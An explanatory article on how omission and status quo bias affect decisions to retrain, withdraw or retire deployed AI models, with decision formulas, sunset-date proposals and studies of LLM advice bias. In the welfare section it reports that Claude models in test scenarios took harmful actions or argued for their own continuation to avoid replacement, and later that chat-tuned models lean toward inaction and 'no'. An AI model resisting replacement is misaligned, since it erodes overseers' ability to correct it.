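# Debiasing and choice architecture for decisions to retrain or withdraw AI models

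## The decision to keep, retrain or withdraw a deployed model

Developers, company boards and regulators decide whether to retrain or withdraw an AI model after it has entered service. By then the model is answering users' questions or running inside other companies' products, and someone has learned something new about it, such as a fault or a way to misuse it. Leaving the model alone may do harm, but so may retraining or withdrawing it. Since the late 1980s, researchers have found that people often weigh these two kinds of harm unevenly and favour whatever is already in place. Debiasing and choice architecture are two approaches to correcting this bias.

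### What can happen to a model in service

A developer can keep a deployed model as it is, restrict who may use it and for what, retrain it, roll it back, or withdraw it. Retraining means changing the model's behaviour by further training, or replacing it with a retrained version. Rolling back means returning users to an earlier version. Withdrawal means taking the model out of service for a specific reason, such as a safety finding, rather than on a schedule.

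Real cases often combine these options. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that made it flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The company began rolling the update back three days later, according to its post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The rollback gave the company time for retraining. While users were on the earlier version, it tested new fixes and revised its use of feedback to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

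In July 2026 OpenAI chose to restrict a model built for long, open-ended tasks. It had paused internal use of the model after safety failures and then restored limited access, according to *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026). The company's tests before deployment had missed the unsafe behaviour, which staff found only by monitoring the model at work. A developer can therefore face this decision however carefully it tested the model.

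In June 2026, Anthropic suspended its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after the US government blocked foreigners from using them. The dispute concerned a possible jailbreak, a technique for getting a model past its safety restrictions. Anthropic objected that such a narrow finding did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, as The Irish Times reported in *Anthropic suspends latest AI models after US blocks access to foreigners* (2026). Dozens of researchers and tech workers signed an open letter, quoted by PBS in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, complaining that the step had "taken the best models away from defenders". By December 2026, *Model deprecations*, Anthropic's public list of its models and their status, showed both as active. Whether or not the government's order was justified, the signatories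 raised a harm that should be weighed in any decision to withdraw a model, since people who use it well also lose access.

Retirement also leaves users without the model, but it differs from withdrawal because it follows an announced schedule, usually when a newer model replaces the old one. Anthropic sorts its models into four states: active, legacy (no further updates), deprecated (still working, but with a retirement date and a recommended replacement) and retired. It gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, whereas the June withdrawal took a matter of hours. Anthropic gave notice for Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 June 2026 and retired it on 5 August. This didn't require finding a fault in Opus 4.1, because Anthropic retires older models to free capacity for new ones.

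People have more reason to hesitate when withdrawing a model for cause. Someone has to decide, often on incomplete evidence, to stop a working product, and then answer for that decision.

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). An unreleased model stays unavailable if its developer does nothing, whereas a deployed model keeps running. Release therefore changes the default, which is the option that takes effect if nobody acts.

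### Omission bias

Omission bias means judging harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by not acting. In the classic experiment, from Ritov and Baron's *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990, reprinted 2000), participants imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could kill some children. Participants gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate.

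Someone who cared only about the child's survival would accept any vaccine risk below 10 in 10,000. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) reports that most participants set their limit well below 9 in 10,000. These participants' average limit was about 5 in 10,000, and some would accept no risk at all.

Those answers give an omission weight, k, which is how many times more heavily a decision-maker counts harm from acting than equal harm from not acting. A person with no bias has k = 1. A parent who will risk at most 5 deaths from the vaccine to avoid 10 from the flu has k = 10/5 = 2. Suppose a developer with the same weight runs a chatbot that gives dangerous advice to 10 users in every 10,000, and a retrained version would give it to 6. The developer counts those 6 as 12, which is more than 10, and keeps the old model, so 4 more users in every 10,000 get dangerous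 advice.

Ritov and Baron also found that reluctance to vaccinate fell sharply when they told participants that the children the vaccine would kill would have died of flu anyway. This condition seldom holds for retraining, since a retrained model will probably fail some users whom the old one served well. Reluctance rose when they mentioned a "risk group" of children especially vulnerable to the vaccine, although the overall risk stayed the same and no test could identify the group. A developer might likewise become more reluctant to update a model after learning that the update will serve some unidentifiable minority badly, even when the estimate of total harm already includes that minority.

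The main critics of the vaccination studies, Connolly and Reb, questioned in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions* (2003) whether the reluctance to vaccinate showed either an omission or a bias. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) sets out the main complaints. Balancing one small probability against another is an odd task, and a plain choice between vaccinating and not vaccinating might measure preferences better. Some people also hold fixed beliefs about life and death that rule out trade-offs. The effect may also depend on showing each participant both the act and the omission, which invites a comparison.

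To meet these objections, Jamison and colleagues repeated a simpler experiment from 1991. A tennis player, John, knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in the house salad dressing. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, the opponent orders it unprompted and John says nothing. In the original study, 10 of 33 people judged John worse when he spoke up, and nobody judged him worse for staying silent. The replication used 313 Americans and two stories, with each person reading only one ending per story. Participants still rated harm by action as morally worse, by a little under half a standard deviation (a measure of how much individual ratings vary around their average). But they expected more regret after inaction, so these results don't support the common idea that people avoid acting because they would regret it more.

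*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) is a meta-analysis of research on whether people judge a harm more harshly when somebody caused it by acting than when somebody let it happen. It combined 49 effects from 21 samples in 13 articles and found an overall effect of g = 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77), where g is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. If one group rated the harm caused by acting and another rated the same harm allowed to happen, a random person from the first group would give a harsher rating than a random person from the second 50 times in 100 if there were no bias. At g = 0.45, that rises to about 62 times in 100, assuming that ratings follow a bell curve. The ends of the interval correspond to about 54 and 71 times in 100, so the true average effect could be barely noticeable or quite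 plain.

The results behind the average also vary a good deal between studies. *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, a 2020 poster by Yeung, Yay and Feldman on an earlier version of the analysis, attributed about 94% of the variation to differences between studies rather than chance. Some studies showed almost no effect, or even a preference for acting. The analysis left out trolley dilemmas, in which harm to one group spares another. Tests for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, were mixed but showed some sign of it, though the effect remained after most of the corrections.

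The effect was weaker for decisions than for judgments of morality and blame. The result on decisions is more relevant to a company choosing what to do with a model, and it is a reason to expect a modest bias. Blame can still influence the choice indirectly. Directors who expect harsher criticism for a botched retraining than for a fault they left alone have a motive to do nothing, even if they weigh the two harms equally.

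### Status quo bias

Status quo bias is a preference for an option because it is already in place, beyond what its merits justify. *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) tested for it with a questionnaire that 486 students completed. One question asked students to imagine inheriting a large sum from a great-uncle and to choose among four investments: a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. In other versions, the great-uncle had already put much of the money into one of the four. Students read that taxes and commissions on switching were insignificant, which removed the obvious practical reason to keep the existing investment.

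When the inheritance had not yet been invested, 32% of students chose municipal bonds. The share rose to 47% when the money was already in municipal bonds, and fell to 21% when it was in something else. The groups were small (the 47% was 9 of 19 students), but the same ordering appeared for 17 of the 24 options in the questions with four options. Xiao, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting status quo bias*, repeated four of the original questions in two experiments with just over 300 Americans each. They found status quo bias in three, including the investment question, but not in a choice of car colour.

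Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised their results in a pair of equations. If N is the share of people who choose an option when no option is already in place, then:

- share when the option is the present state = 0.17 + 0.83 × N
- share when some other option is the present state = 0.83 × N

Being the status quo is therefore worth 17 percentage points, however appealing the option is, and weak options gain the most in relative terms. An option that 10% of people would choose if there were no status quo is chosen by about 25% when it is the status quo. The researchers tested sets of two to four options. If the equations also held for five, and keeping, restricting, retraining, rolling back and withdrawing a model were equally attractive, about 34% of decision-makers would keep it and about 17% would choose each alternative.

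These choices were hypothetical, with no money at stake. Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected real decisions to show more of the bias, because habit, company policy and a person's public commitment to an earlier choice all add to it. These pressures are common in a firm that has launched a product under its own name.

### Telling the two biases apart

Leaving the great-uncle's portfolio alone both preserved the present state and required no action, so the experiment could not show whether people preferred the present state or inaction. *Status-quo and omission biases* (Ritov and Baron, 1992) separated the two with scenarios in which change would happen unless somebody acted. People still preferred inaction, even though it led to change. Much of what looks like attachment to the present state may therefore be reluctance to act, but probably not all of it, because Baron and Ritov later found a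 separate preference for the present state.

The two biases usually push toward the same decision about a deployed model, but not if the model has a sunset date, a date on which it leaves service unless someone renews it.

| Situation | If nobody acts | Omission bias favours | Status quo bias favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in service, no end date | It stays in service | Keeping it | Keeping it |
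| Model in service, sunset date near | It leaves service | Letting it lapse | Renewing it |
| Finished model, not yet released | It stays unreleased | Not releasing it | Not releasing it |

### Where the model's own welfare comes in

Some people think an AI model may have interests, meaning that things could go better or worse for the model itself, and that retraining or withdrawing it could harm those interests. Anyone who takes this possibility seriously has one more potential harm to count against retraining or withdrawing a model.

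Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, from November 2025, is an unusually direct statement of this concern by a developer. The company listed four costs of retiring a model:

- Safety: in tests, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid replacement when they had no other recourse.
- Users: some people value a particular model's character, even when a newer one is more capable.
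- Research: scientists lose the chance to study older models alongside new ones.
- Welfare: models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences that retirement affects.

Anthropic listed welfare last and introduced it with the words "most speculatively". Its evidence on safety is firmer, though it comes from fictional scenarios. In these, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced being taken offline, especially if its replacement did not share its values. The role of values is relevant to retraining, which can change a model's values without taking the model offline.

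Anthropic still retires models. It has promised to preserve the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of every public release for at least as long as the company exists, so retirement need not be final. It also interviews models before retiring them. Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers about its own retirement were broadly neutral. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired in January 2026, remains available to paying users. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, however, Anthropic does not promise to do the same for other models, and it writes that it remains uncertain about the moral status of its models.

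Concern for a model's welfare can also be a reason not to keep it. In the November statement, Anthropic also said that aspects of a model's deployment or use might go against its interests, and keeping the model in use would prolong these. Omission bias makes such possible harms easy to overlook. A board with k = 2 would give a possible harm to the model from retraining twice the weight of an equal harm from leaving it deployed.

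### Debiasing and choice architecture

Debiasing is meant to change how people think. Before choosing, decision-makers work through questions and exercises, such as asking whether a change in the opposite direction would look equally unattractive. Choice architecture is the design of how options are presented, including which one takes effect if nobody acts. That option, the default, is its most powerful tool, and it does not depend on people thinking differently.

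Early research suggests that awareness alone may not cure omission bias or status quo bias. Baron and Ritov observed that omission bias occurs even when people know about it. When Samuelson and Zeckhauser told participants about status quo bias after their experiments, most readily accepted that people in general showed it but were slightly sceptical that they would do so themselves. Samuelson and Zeckhauser saw no obvious way to avoid the bias beyond asking decision-makers to weigh all the options evenhandedly.

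Suppose a board meets every quarter to review a model with a known, moderate fault. With debiasing, the members complete an exercise before they vote, and the model stays in service until they vote to remove it. With choice architecture, the members prepare as usual, but the model is withdrawn on 1 March unless they vote to renew it. If the board cancels its February meeting, the debiasing exercise never happens and the model keeps running. Under choice architecture, the model is withdrawn on 1 March despite the cancellation, which is an improvement only if its users are better off without it.

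## Telling a bias from a good reason to leave a model alone

### A decision rule

Whether people are better off without a model depends on what they risk if it stays and what they lose if it goes. Let p be the chance that keeping the model causes harm, H the size of that harm, and C the cost of acting, whether by retraining or by withdrawal. An unbiased decision-maker acts when:

pH > C

A decision-maker with omission weight k counts the cost of acting k times over, and acts only when:

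pH > kC

Suppose a model has a 4% chance of causing a harm of 100 units, and replacing it would cost 3 units. The expected harm of keeping it is 0.04 × 100 = 4 units, which is more than 3, so the developer should replace it. A developer who multiplies the replacement cost by k = 2 compares 4 with 2 × 3 = 6 and keeps the model.

The bias changes the decision only in fairly close cases. With the same H and C, a developer with k = 2 wrongly keeps the model when p is between 3% and 6%. Below that range both developers keep the model, and above it both act. A decision-maker is indifferent when the weight k equals pH/C, which is 4/3 here. If the expected harm were 30 instead of 4, only someone with k above 10 would refuse to act, and a board that still refused would probably have some other reason.

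This simple illustrative model assumes that acting removes the whole risk and that one harm of 100 is as bad as a hundred harms of 1. It also multiplies every loss by k, although few people feel as guilty about engineers' time as about an injured user. Finally, it treats p as known, but a developer would have to estimate it, preferably from comparable past cases.

The k of 2 comes from the flu-vaccine answers described earlier. It is based on an average that Baron and Ritov reported for only the participants who showed reluctance, so it does not describe people in general. No finite k describes those who would accept no vaccine risk at all. The average also hides differences among the rest. Two people who would tolerate 2 and 8 deaths average 5, but their weights are 5 and 1.25.

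The value of k also probably varies between decisions. If people simply gave acts more weight than omissions, the bias should be stronger for losses than for gains. Baron and Ritov tested this in a 1994 paper by asking 62 students to compare two investors who ended the year with the same result, one after switching shares and one after staying put. When the other choice would have paid better, 42 of the 62 thought the investor who stayed put would feel better. The number was the same whether the investors had made or lost money. The experiment measured expected feelings rather than choices, but it suggests that k conveniently summarizes people's answers without describing how they reach them.

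### What belongs in the cost of acting

An outsider cannot work out k from a board's decision to keep a faulty model. A board with k = 2 and C = 3 acts only when the expected harm exceeds 6, and so does an unbiased board with C = 6. The boards may also disagree about p. *Psychological biases play a part in vaccination decisions* (MPR News, 2015) describes research in which parents who objected to the DPT vaccine, which protects against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus, were more likely than others to think vaccinating was the more dangerous choice. Those parents may have had the facts wrong, but a person can refuse a vaccine they believe is dangerous without having any omission bias. Parents can also have both the belief and the bias. Baron and Ritov cite a survey by Asch and colleagues (1993) in which omission bias correlated with mothers' resistance to the same vaccine.

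Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), who devised the salad-dressing story, would call a gap between acts and omissions a bias only if both cases involved the same intentions, outcomes and knowledge, and the difference in effort was trivial. The cases also had to match in whether they overrode someone's autonomy or set a precedent. Decisions about real models rarely meet all these conditions. Retraining takes effort, and a firm that withdraws one model over a narrow jailbreak may find it hard to keep others with similar weaknesses. Differences like these are legitimate reasons to hesitate, and they belong in C.

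A board can tell good reasons from bias by writing down each cost before it votes. The invented figures below add up to the 3 units in the example above.

| Cost of acting | Working | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Users' reliance on the model's particular habits and style | Direct estimate | 0.8 |
| Migration faults, when software built around the old model breaks | Direct estimate | 0.9 |
| Lost research access | Direct estimate | 0.1 |
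| Retraining makes something else worse | 2% chance of a fault of size 50 | 1.0 |
| Harm to the model itself | 1% chance that it has welfare × harm of 20 | 0.2 |
| Total | | 3.0 |

An attempt to improve a deployed model can make something else worse, as the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users did. A careful board weights that risk by its probability, just as it weights the harm from keeping the model. If a director instead assumes the worst case and enters the possible new fault at its full size of 50, C rises from 3 to 52 and no plausible finding would justify retraining. The director would then be treating the two risks unequally, even with k set to 1.

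A board can make a similar mistake by comparing harms over different periods. Most of the disruption to users from moving to a new model happens once, whereas the old model's fault can do harm for as long as the model runs. If the 4% in the example is an annual risk and the model would otherwise run for two more years, the chance of harm is nearly 8%, and even a board with k = 2 should act. A board that weighs one quarter's risk against all the disruption of migration will keep postponing the change. From outside, this would look just like omission bias, but the remedy is to compare harm and disruption over the same period.

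Some reasons for leaving a model alone don't belong in C. The money already spent on training the old model is gone whether or not the model stays. Directors' fear of criticism is a burden on the directors, and they should ignore it if their job is to decide for users.

### Welfare on both sides of the comparison

The table includes the model's possible welfare only as a reason against acting. A full comparison would also include the harm the model might suffer by staying in service, for example if it spends much of its time on abusive conversations.

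Let q be the chance that the model has welfare, W the harm to it from retraining or withdrawal, and V the harm to it from staying in service. If C now covers only the other costs, an unbiased decision-maker acts when:

pH + qV > C + qW

Rearranging gives:

pH > C + q(W − V)

In the example, the other costs are 2.8, q is 1% and W is 20. If service does the model no harm, V is 0 and the threshold for acting is 2.8 + 0.2 = 3. If staying in service would harm the model by 50, the threshold falls to 2.8 − 0.3 = 2.5, so concern for the model strengthens the case for acting.

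The probability q that a model has welfare affects how much welfare matters to the decision, but not which option it favours. Before a board treats growing confidence that its model has welfare as a reason to keep it, the members need a view on whether service or removal would be worse for the model. Even at a q of 1%, someone who puts W at 1,000 would add 10 units to the expected harm of acting, so a low q doesn't settle the matter either. Anyone who considers harms that large from removal should also consider whether service could cause equally large ones.

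W also depends on what the developer does. It is probably smaller if the developer stores a withdrawn model's weights instead of deleting them.

It is also unclear which of these harms k would inflate. One could argue that keeping a model in service is an act, because answering users requires running servers. On that view, a board with k = 2 should feel equally reluctant about V and W.

### Reasons not to presume a bias

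Critics have challenged omission bias most directly in the vaccination research, which is also the source of the k of 2. In experiments for their 2003 paper, Connolly and Reb asked 103 undergraduates and 192 other adults whether they would vaccinate when the vaccine and the disease carried balanced risks. An unbiased person who cared only about those risks would be indifferent, and anyone with k above 1 would decline. A clear majority in both groups chose to vaccinate. Two further experiments found problems with the earlier measures that could make most people appear to oppose vaccination when they did not.

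Connolly and Reb found that intentions to vaccinate a child depended more on expected regret than on whether harm would come from action or inaction. Some participants thought they would feel worse if the vaccine hurt the child, and others if the disease did, so the wish to avoid regret led some people to refuse the vaccine and others to choose it. Few mentioned action or inaction when they explained their choices. If directors think the same way, a board's reluctance to withdraw a model could come from vividly imagining angry users, and a few detailed accounts of people the model had harmed might reverse it.

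Baron and Ritov (2004) replied in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality* with new data that showed omission bias under methods they considered appropriate. They accepted that people differ substantially and that some have the opposite bias, but argued that omission bias would be worth worrying about even if only a substantial minority had it. That argument has force for a board, because three reluctant members can block a withdrawal that needs six votes out of eight.

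Their data also suggested that people respond largely to whether they cause harm directly or indirectly, and less to whether they act. This could make retraining feel worse than withdrawal, because the developer's changes produce any dangerous advice a retrained model gives, while any harm from withdrawing a model depends on what people do next without its help. No one seems to have tested this with AI developers, but this possibility is a reason to estimate k separately for each option.

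Feldman, Kutscher and Yay (2020), in *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making*, reviewed more than 35 years of research and judged the evidence for omission bias more favourably than Connolly and Reb did. They acknowledged the criticism of the vaccination studies but found wide support for the bias in moral judgments and other areas. They also argued that the bias depends largely on what people regard as normal. People tend to regret a bad outcome more when it followed unusual behaviour, and doing nothing is often, but not always, normal.

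An earlier loss can make action seem normal. People usually regret action more than inaction, but in experiments by Zeelenberg and colleagues (2002), this tendency weakened, and sometimes reversed, when the decision followed a loss. A public safety failure may have the same effect on a board deciding what to do about a deployed model. Omission bias would then be weakest just after an incident, when everyone expects a response, and stronger when staff know about a fault that has not yet visibly hurt anyone.

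A person's past behaviour and other people's expectations also affect what seems normal. A company that ships updates every few weeks may see retraining as routine but still consider it extraordinary to take a popular product offline. In that company, the bias would mainly affect decisions about withdrawal.

Past inaction can create a bias that psychologists call inaction inertia. People who have passed up an attractive opportunity become less willing to take a later one that is less attractive but still worthwhile. Suppose a board declines to retrain a model in January, when retraining would cost 2 units, and the cost rises to 3 by April. If the expected harm from not retraining is 4, retraining is still worthwhile in April, but the board may refuse because it missed the lower cost. This gives boards a reason to make a fresh decision at each review, based on current costs.

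### What a developer's role implies

People excuse omissions less readily when someone was responsible for preventing the harm. In *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions*, Haidt and Baron (1996) ran three experiments using stories about harmful acts, such as lying, and equivalent omissions, such as intentionally withholding the truth. They varied how close the two characters were (friends or strangers, for example) and whether one was the other's superior. Participants judged the acts worse overall, but the gap was smaller when the character's role carried more responsibility. In those cases, participants seemed to focus on the outcome rather than on whether the character had broken a prohibition. Hamilton and Sanders made a related argument in 1981, that people hold authorities more responsible than those with lower status, as described by Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar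 (2018).

A developer's role carries a lot of responsibility. The company trained the model, chose to release it and can see how it behaves in use. If the model runs only on the company's servers, nobody else can retrain it. Outsiders who reason like Haidt and Baron's participants would give little weight to the defence that the company had merely left a dangerous model running.

Many philosophers who think that doing harm is worse than allowing it still accept that promises, contracts and roles can create duties to prevent harm. A developer with such a duty can't justify a k of 2 by saying that doing harm is generally worse than allowing it. Its contracts may also create a duty to keep a model available. If it promised customers access until a certain date, the harm from breaking that promise belongs in C.

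*Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment* (Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues, 2021) examines a practical reason for punishing acts more than omissions. When someone drops litter on a beach, it is easier to punish that person than everyone nearby who failed to pick it up. The argument is much weaker for a faulty model that only one company can fix.

They tested whether people adjust to such differences in a game for real money. In one version, a player in a group of five could gain 40 tokens by making another player lose 120. Either of two other players could then undo the loss at a cost of 40 tokens, which they shared if both stepped in. Afterwards, an unaffected player proposed fines, and the victim accepted or rejected them. In the other version, two players had to act to cause the loss, and one player's failure to repair it was enough for it to stand, so fining the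 player who had done nothing became the more efficient policy.

Across the experiments, which involved 580 people, participants still preferred to punish those who had acted, but they also punished many who had failed to help. They responded a little to the change in efficiency. A developer that is the only party able to fix a fault should therefore expect considerable blame for leaving it, but perhaps less than for causing the same harm through an update.

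These studies measured how people judge and punish others. They did not measure whether people in responsible roles make less biased choices themselves. The research gives a developer good reason to aim for k = 1, but little assurance that its staff already decide that way.

### Commercial pressure and action bias

Developers often gain from replacing a model. An old model takes up computing capacity that a newer one could use, and each additional version needs maintenance. If B is the developer's own gain from acting, a company that adds it to the comparison acts when:

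pH + B > kC

If a model has an expected harm of only 2 and the usual cost of 3, its users would be better off if it stayed. But if the company gains 5 from replacing it, the left side is 7, which exceeds 6, so even a company with k = 2 replaces it. Omission bias may therefore matter little for scheduled retirement. The greater danger there could be that companies move users off a model too soon. Anthropic's practice of retiring older models to free capacity is consistent with this, although it does not show that any particular retirement came too early.

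Withdrawal for cause often has the opposite effect on the company's finances. The company may have no replacement ready, and it loses revenue while customers look elsewhere. Suppose that B is −2, the expected harm is 4 and C is 3. The left side is then 2, so the company keeps the model even with k = 1. Users would have been better off without the model, but the company kept it because of a conflict of interest rather than a bias. An exercise that makes directors aware of omission bias would not reduce the lost revenue. A regulator acting for the public could leave B out and reach a different decision from the same estimates.

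OpenAI could roll back the GPT-4o update within days without withdrawing its product because an earlier version was available. Omission bias probably has more influence when there is no such substitute, the known fault is moderate and the public has not noticed it. In those cases, the company also has a commercial reason to leave the model alone.

Action bias is the tendency to act when leaving things alone would be better. In the decision rule, it corresponds to k below 1. If the expected harm is 2 and the cost of acting is 3, the board should leave the model alone, but a board with k = 0.5 counts the cost as 1.5 and acts. Patt and Zeckhauser suggested in 2000 that people sometimes have this bias in environmental decisions, and Baron and Ritov found it in some of their own participants. Action bias seems most likely in a company that has just had a public failure and wants to be seen responding.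 It might rush out a retrained model with worse faults than the old one. Pressing every board to act sooner would make this problem worse, so a board should check for bias in both directions.

### Omission bias in advice from language models

A developer's staff may ask a language model to help with the decision, and the model's advice can have the same bias. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In dilemmas where weighing harms and benefits conflicted with following a moral rule, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Two further studies, with 474 and 491 participants, found the same result, one using everyday problems adapted from Reddit posts.

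The research tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. In questions about helping others at some personal cost, the models chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required action and an average of 99.25% of the time when it required none. People chose it about half the time either way.

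Cheung and colleagues also found that most of the models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. 404 Media reported that the gap between their "yes" and "no" answers ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for people. Such a model could answer "no" to a director who asks whether to withdraw a product, and also "no" to a colleague who asks whether to keep it in service. The researchers compared models with and without the extra training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training was the likely source of both biases.

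Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of models, some of them newer, in *OMIT the Action*. They wrote two versions of each of 218 moral dilemmas. In one, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend will put it out of its misery if the driver says so. In the other version, the friend is about to do it and will go ahead unless the driver objects. If a model recommends doing nothing both times, its advice leads to opposite outcomes for the deer, and the researchers counted this as omission bias. They counted recommending intervention both times as action bias.

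| Model | Omission bias | Action bias | Same outcome favoured in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

These rates are higher than a typical set of dilemmas would produce, because Lee and colleagues selected cases on which moral theories disagreed. On a random sample from the full pool, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of omission bias was 8.3%. Also, "no" meant doing nothing in both versions, so a model that tends to say "no" would appear to have omission bias. Even so, the direction of a model's inconsistent answers matters to anyone seeking its advice. Claude Sonnet 4.5's nearly all favoured inaction, while Grok 4.3's leaned slightly toward intervening.

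Larger models had less omission bias than smaller ones from the same family. In Llama 3.1, the rate fell from 49.1% for the 8-billion-parameter version to 11.0% for the 70-billion-parameter version. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* tested two OpenAI models on the trolley problem, asking each 1,000 times whether to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. GPT-4o said yes 41.5% of the time, and o1-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, said yes 99.2% of the time. The test used only one version of the dilemma, so o1-mini's answers may reflect the number of deaths or just a greater tendency to act.

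Lee and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias in eight of the models by changing the instructions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut the average rate of omission bias from 30.0% to 14.0%, but action bias rose from 6.2% to 14.3%. Asking for a general moral principle first had a similar, smaller effect. Two exercises that resemble debiasing techniques for people increased omission bias, to 40.4% when the models had to argue against their first answer and to 56.7% when they had to imagine the default reversed. In both exercises the models gave an answer before reconsidering it, and the researchers suspect that the models then rationalised an early preference for inaction.

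Staff can write the reverse case themselves instead of relying on the advising model to imagine it. They would give the adviser the same facts in two separate conversations and change only the default. In one, the model under review stays in service unless the board withdraws it. In the other, it leaves service unless the board renews it. If the adviser recommends doing nothing both times, or intervening both times, its recommendation depends on the default and the board should disregard it.

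## Setting an end date when a model is deployed

A board can change the actual default, as well as the one it describes to an adviser, by setting an end date when it deploys the model. Before launch, no customer depends on the model and no director has defended it in public, so the directors can agree on criteria for keeping it before they know whether it will meet them.

### The choices behind a sunset date

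The developer has to decide how long the model's first term lasts, who may renew it, what evidence they need, how long each renewal lasts and how many renewals are allowed. It also has to decide what happens to users if the term ends without a renewal.

Short terms mean many reviews, and long terms leave faults waiting for one. Suppose there is a 30% chance each year that a model develops a moderate fault, which does 4 units of harm a year until someone deals with it. Each review takes staff time worth 0.15 units. A fault appears, on average, halfway through a term. If the board deals with faults only at reviews, a term of T years costs roughly this much per year:

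0.3 × 4 × T/2 + 0.15/T

| Term | Harm while faults wait | Cost of reviews | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 6 months | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 12 months | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 18 months | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The best term in this example is six months. It would fall to three months if faults did four times as much harm. The figures are invented, and the formula leaves out the burden on customers, who have to prepare for a possible shutdown at the end of every term.

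The team that sells a model is a poor choice to decide whether to renew it, because it loses revenue if the model is withdrawn. The voting rule also matters, because requiring six of eight votes for renewal lets three directors end a model, while requiring six for withdrawal lets three keep it running. Under a simple majority, three directors could do neither.

Renewal should depend on evidence gathered since the last decision, such as incident reports, new safety tests of the model and its likely replacement, and an updated table of the drawbacks of retraining or withdrawing the model. The developer also needs a rule for missing evidence, because if the board may renew without a safety test, a team that expects a bad result has a reason to skip the test.

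Unlimited renewals can become a formality, but a strict cap on their number will eventually remove a model that still serves people well. One compromise is to make each renewal shorter than the last. Another is to require more senior approval after the second renewal.

If the model shuts down on its end date, its harm stops, but any software that customers have not moved to another model breaks. An automatic upgrade keeps that software running on a newer model, which may behave in ways customers have never tested. Restricting access, for instance by closing the model to new users, reduces the harm without ending it. Any of these may take effect without a decision, for example because a meeting was cancelled, so the developer should choose the one it would find most acceptable in that case.

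### How a default reverses omission bias

With no end date, a developer with omission weight k withdraws a model only when pH > kC. With a sunset date, renewal is the act, so the developer multiplies the harm from keeping the model by k and renews only when:

k × pH < C, or pH < C/k

With C = 3 and k = 2, the developer renews the model only if the expected harm is below 1.5. Without the end date, the developer would keep it at any expected harm up to 6.

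| Expected harm of keeping the model | No end date | Sunset date | Better for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| 1.5 to 3 | Stays | Leaves | Stays |
| 3 to 6 | Stays | Leaves | Leaves |
| Above 6 | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |

Between 1.5 and 6, the default alone determines the outcome. The sunset date corrects the mistakes between 3 and 6 but causes new ones between 1.5 and 3. For a developer with a milder bias of k = 1.25, the default matters only between 2.4 and 3.75.

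The new mistakes are smaller in this example. Keeping a model with an expected harm just under 6 leaves users nearly 3 units worse off than withdrawing it, while withdrawing one with an expected harm just over 1.5 leaves them nearly 1.5 units worse off than keeping it. But the new mistakes may be much more common. Suppose some of a developer's models have an expected harm of 2 and the rest have 5. With no end dates, the developer keeps them all, and users are 2 units worse off for each riskier model. With sunset dates, it lets them all lapse, and users are 1 unit worse off for each safer one. Sunset dates are better for users only if more than a third of the models are the riskier kind. This is a reason to use them for models in sensitive work, such as medical advice, before applying them to everything.

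Commercial pressure strengthens the case for a sunset date. If the company would lose 2 units of revenue by withdrawing the model, then with no end date it acts only when pH > 6 + 2 = 8. With a sunset date, it renews when 2 × pH < 3 + 2, so when expected harm is below 2.5. That is much closer to the correct threshold of 3, because the company's desire to keep its revenue partly offsets its reluctance to renew. A larger loss of revenue would push the threshold above 3. At 5 units, the company would renew any model with an expected harm below 4.

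An announced date may also help by lowering C itself, whether or not anyone is biased. In the earlier table of costs, migration faults accounted for 0.9 of the 3 units. If a year's warning let customers test a replacement properly and cut that share to 0.4, C would fall to 2.5.

The derivation assumes that directors see a lapse as something they allow rather than do. But a director who voted for the date may feel responsible for what happens on it. Status quo bias also favors renewal, and after several renewals, signing another may feel like doing nothing. Each of these effects would shrink the reversal, so a developer shouldn't count on a sunset date to overcorrect by the full amount.

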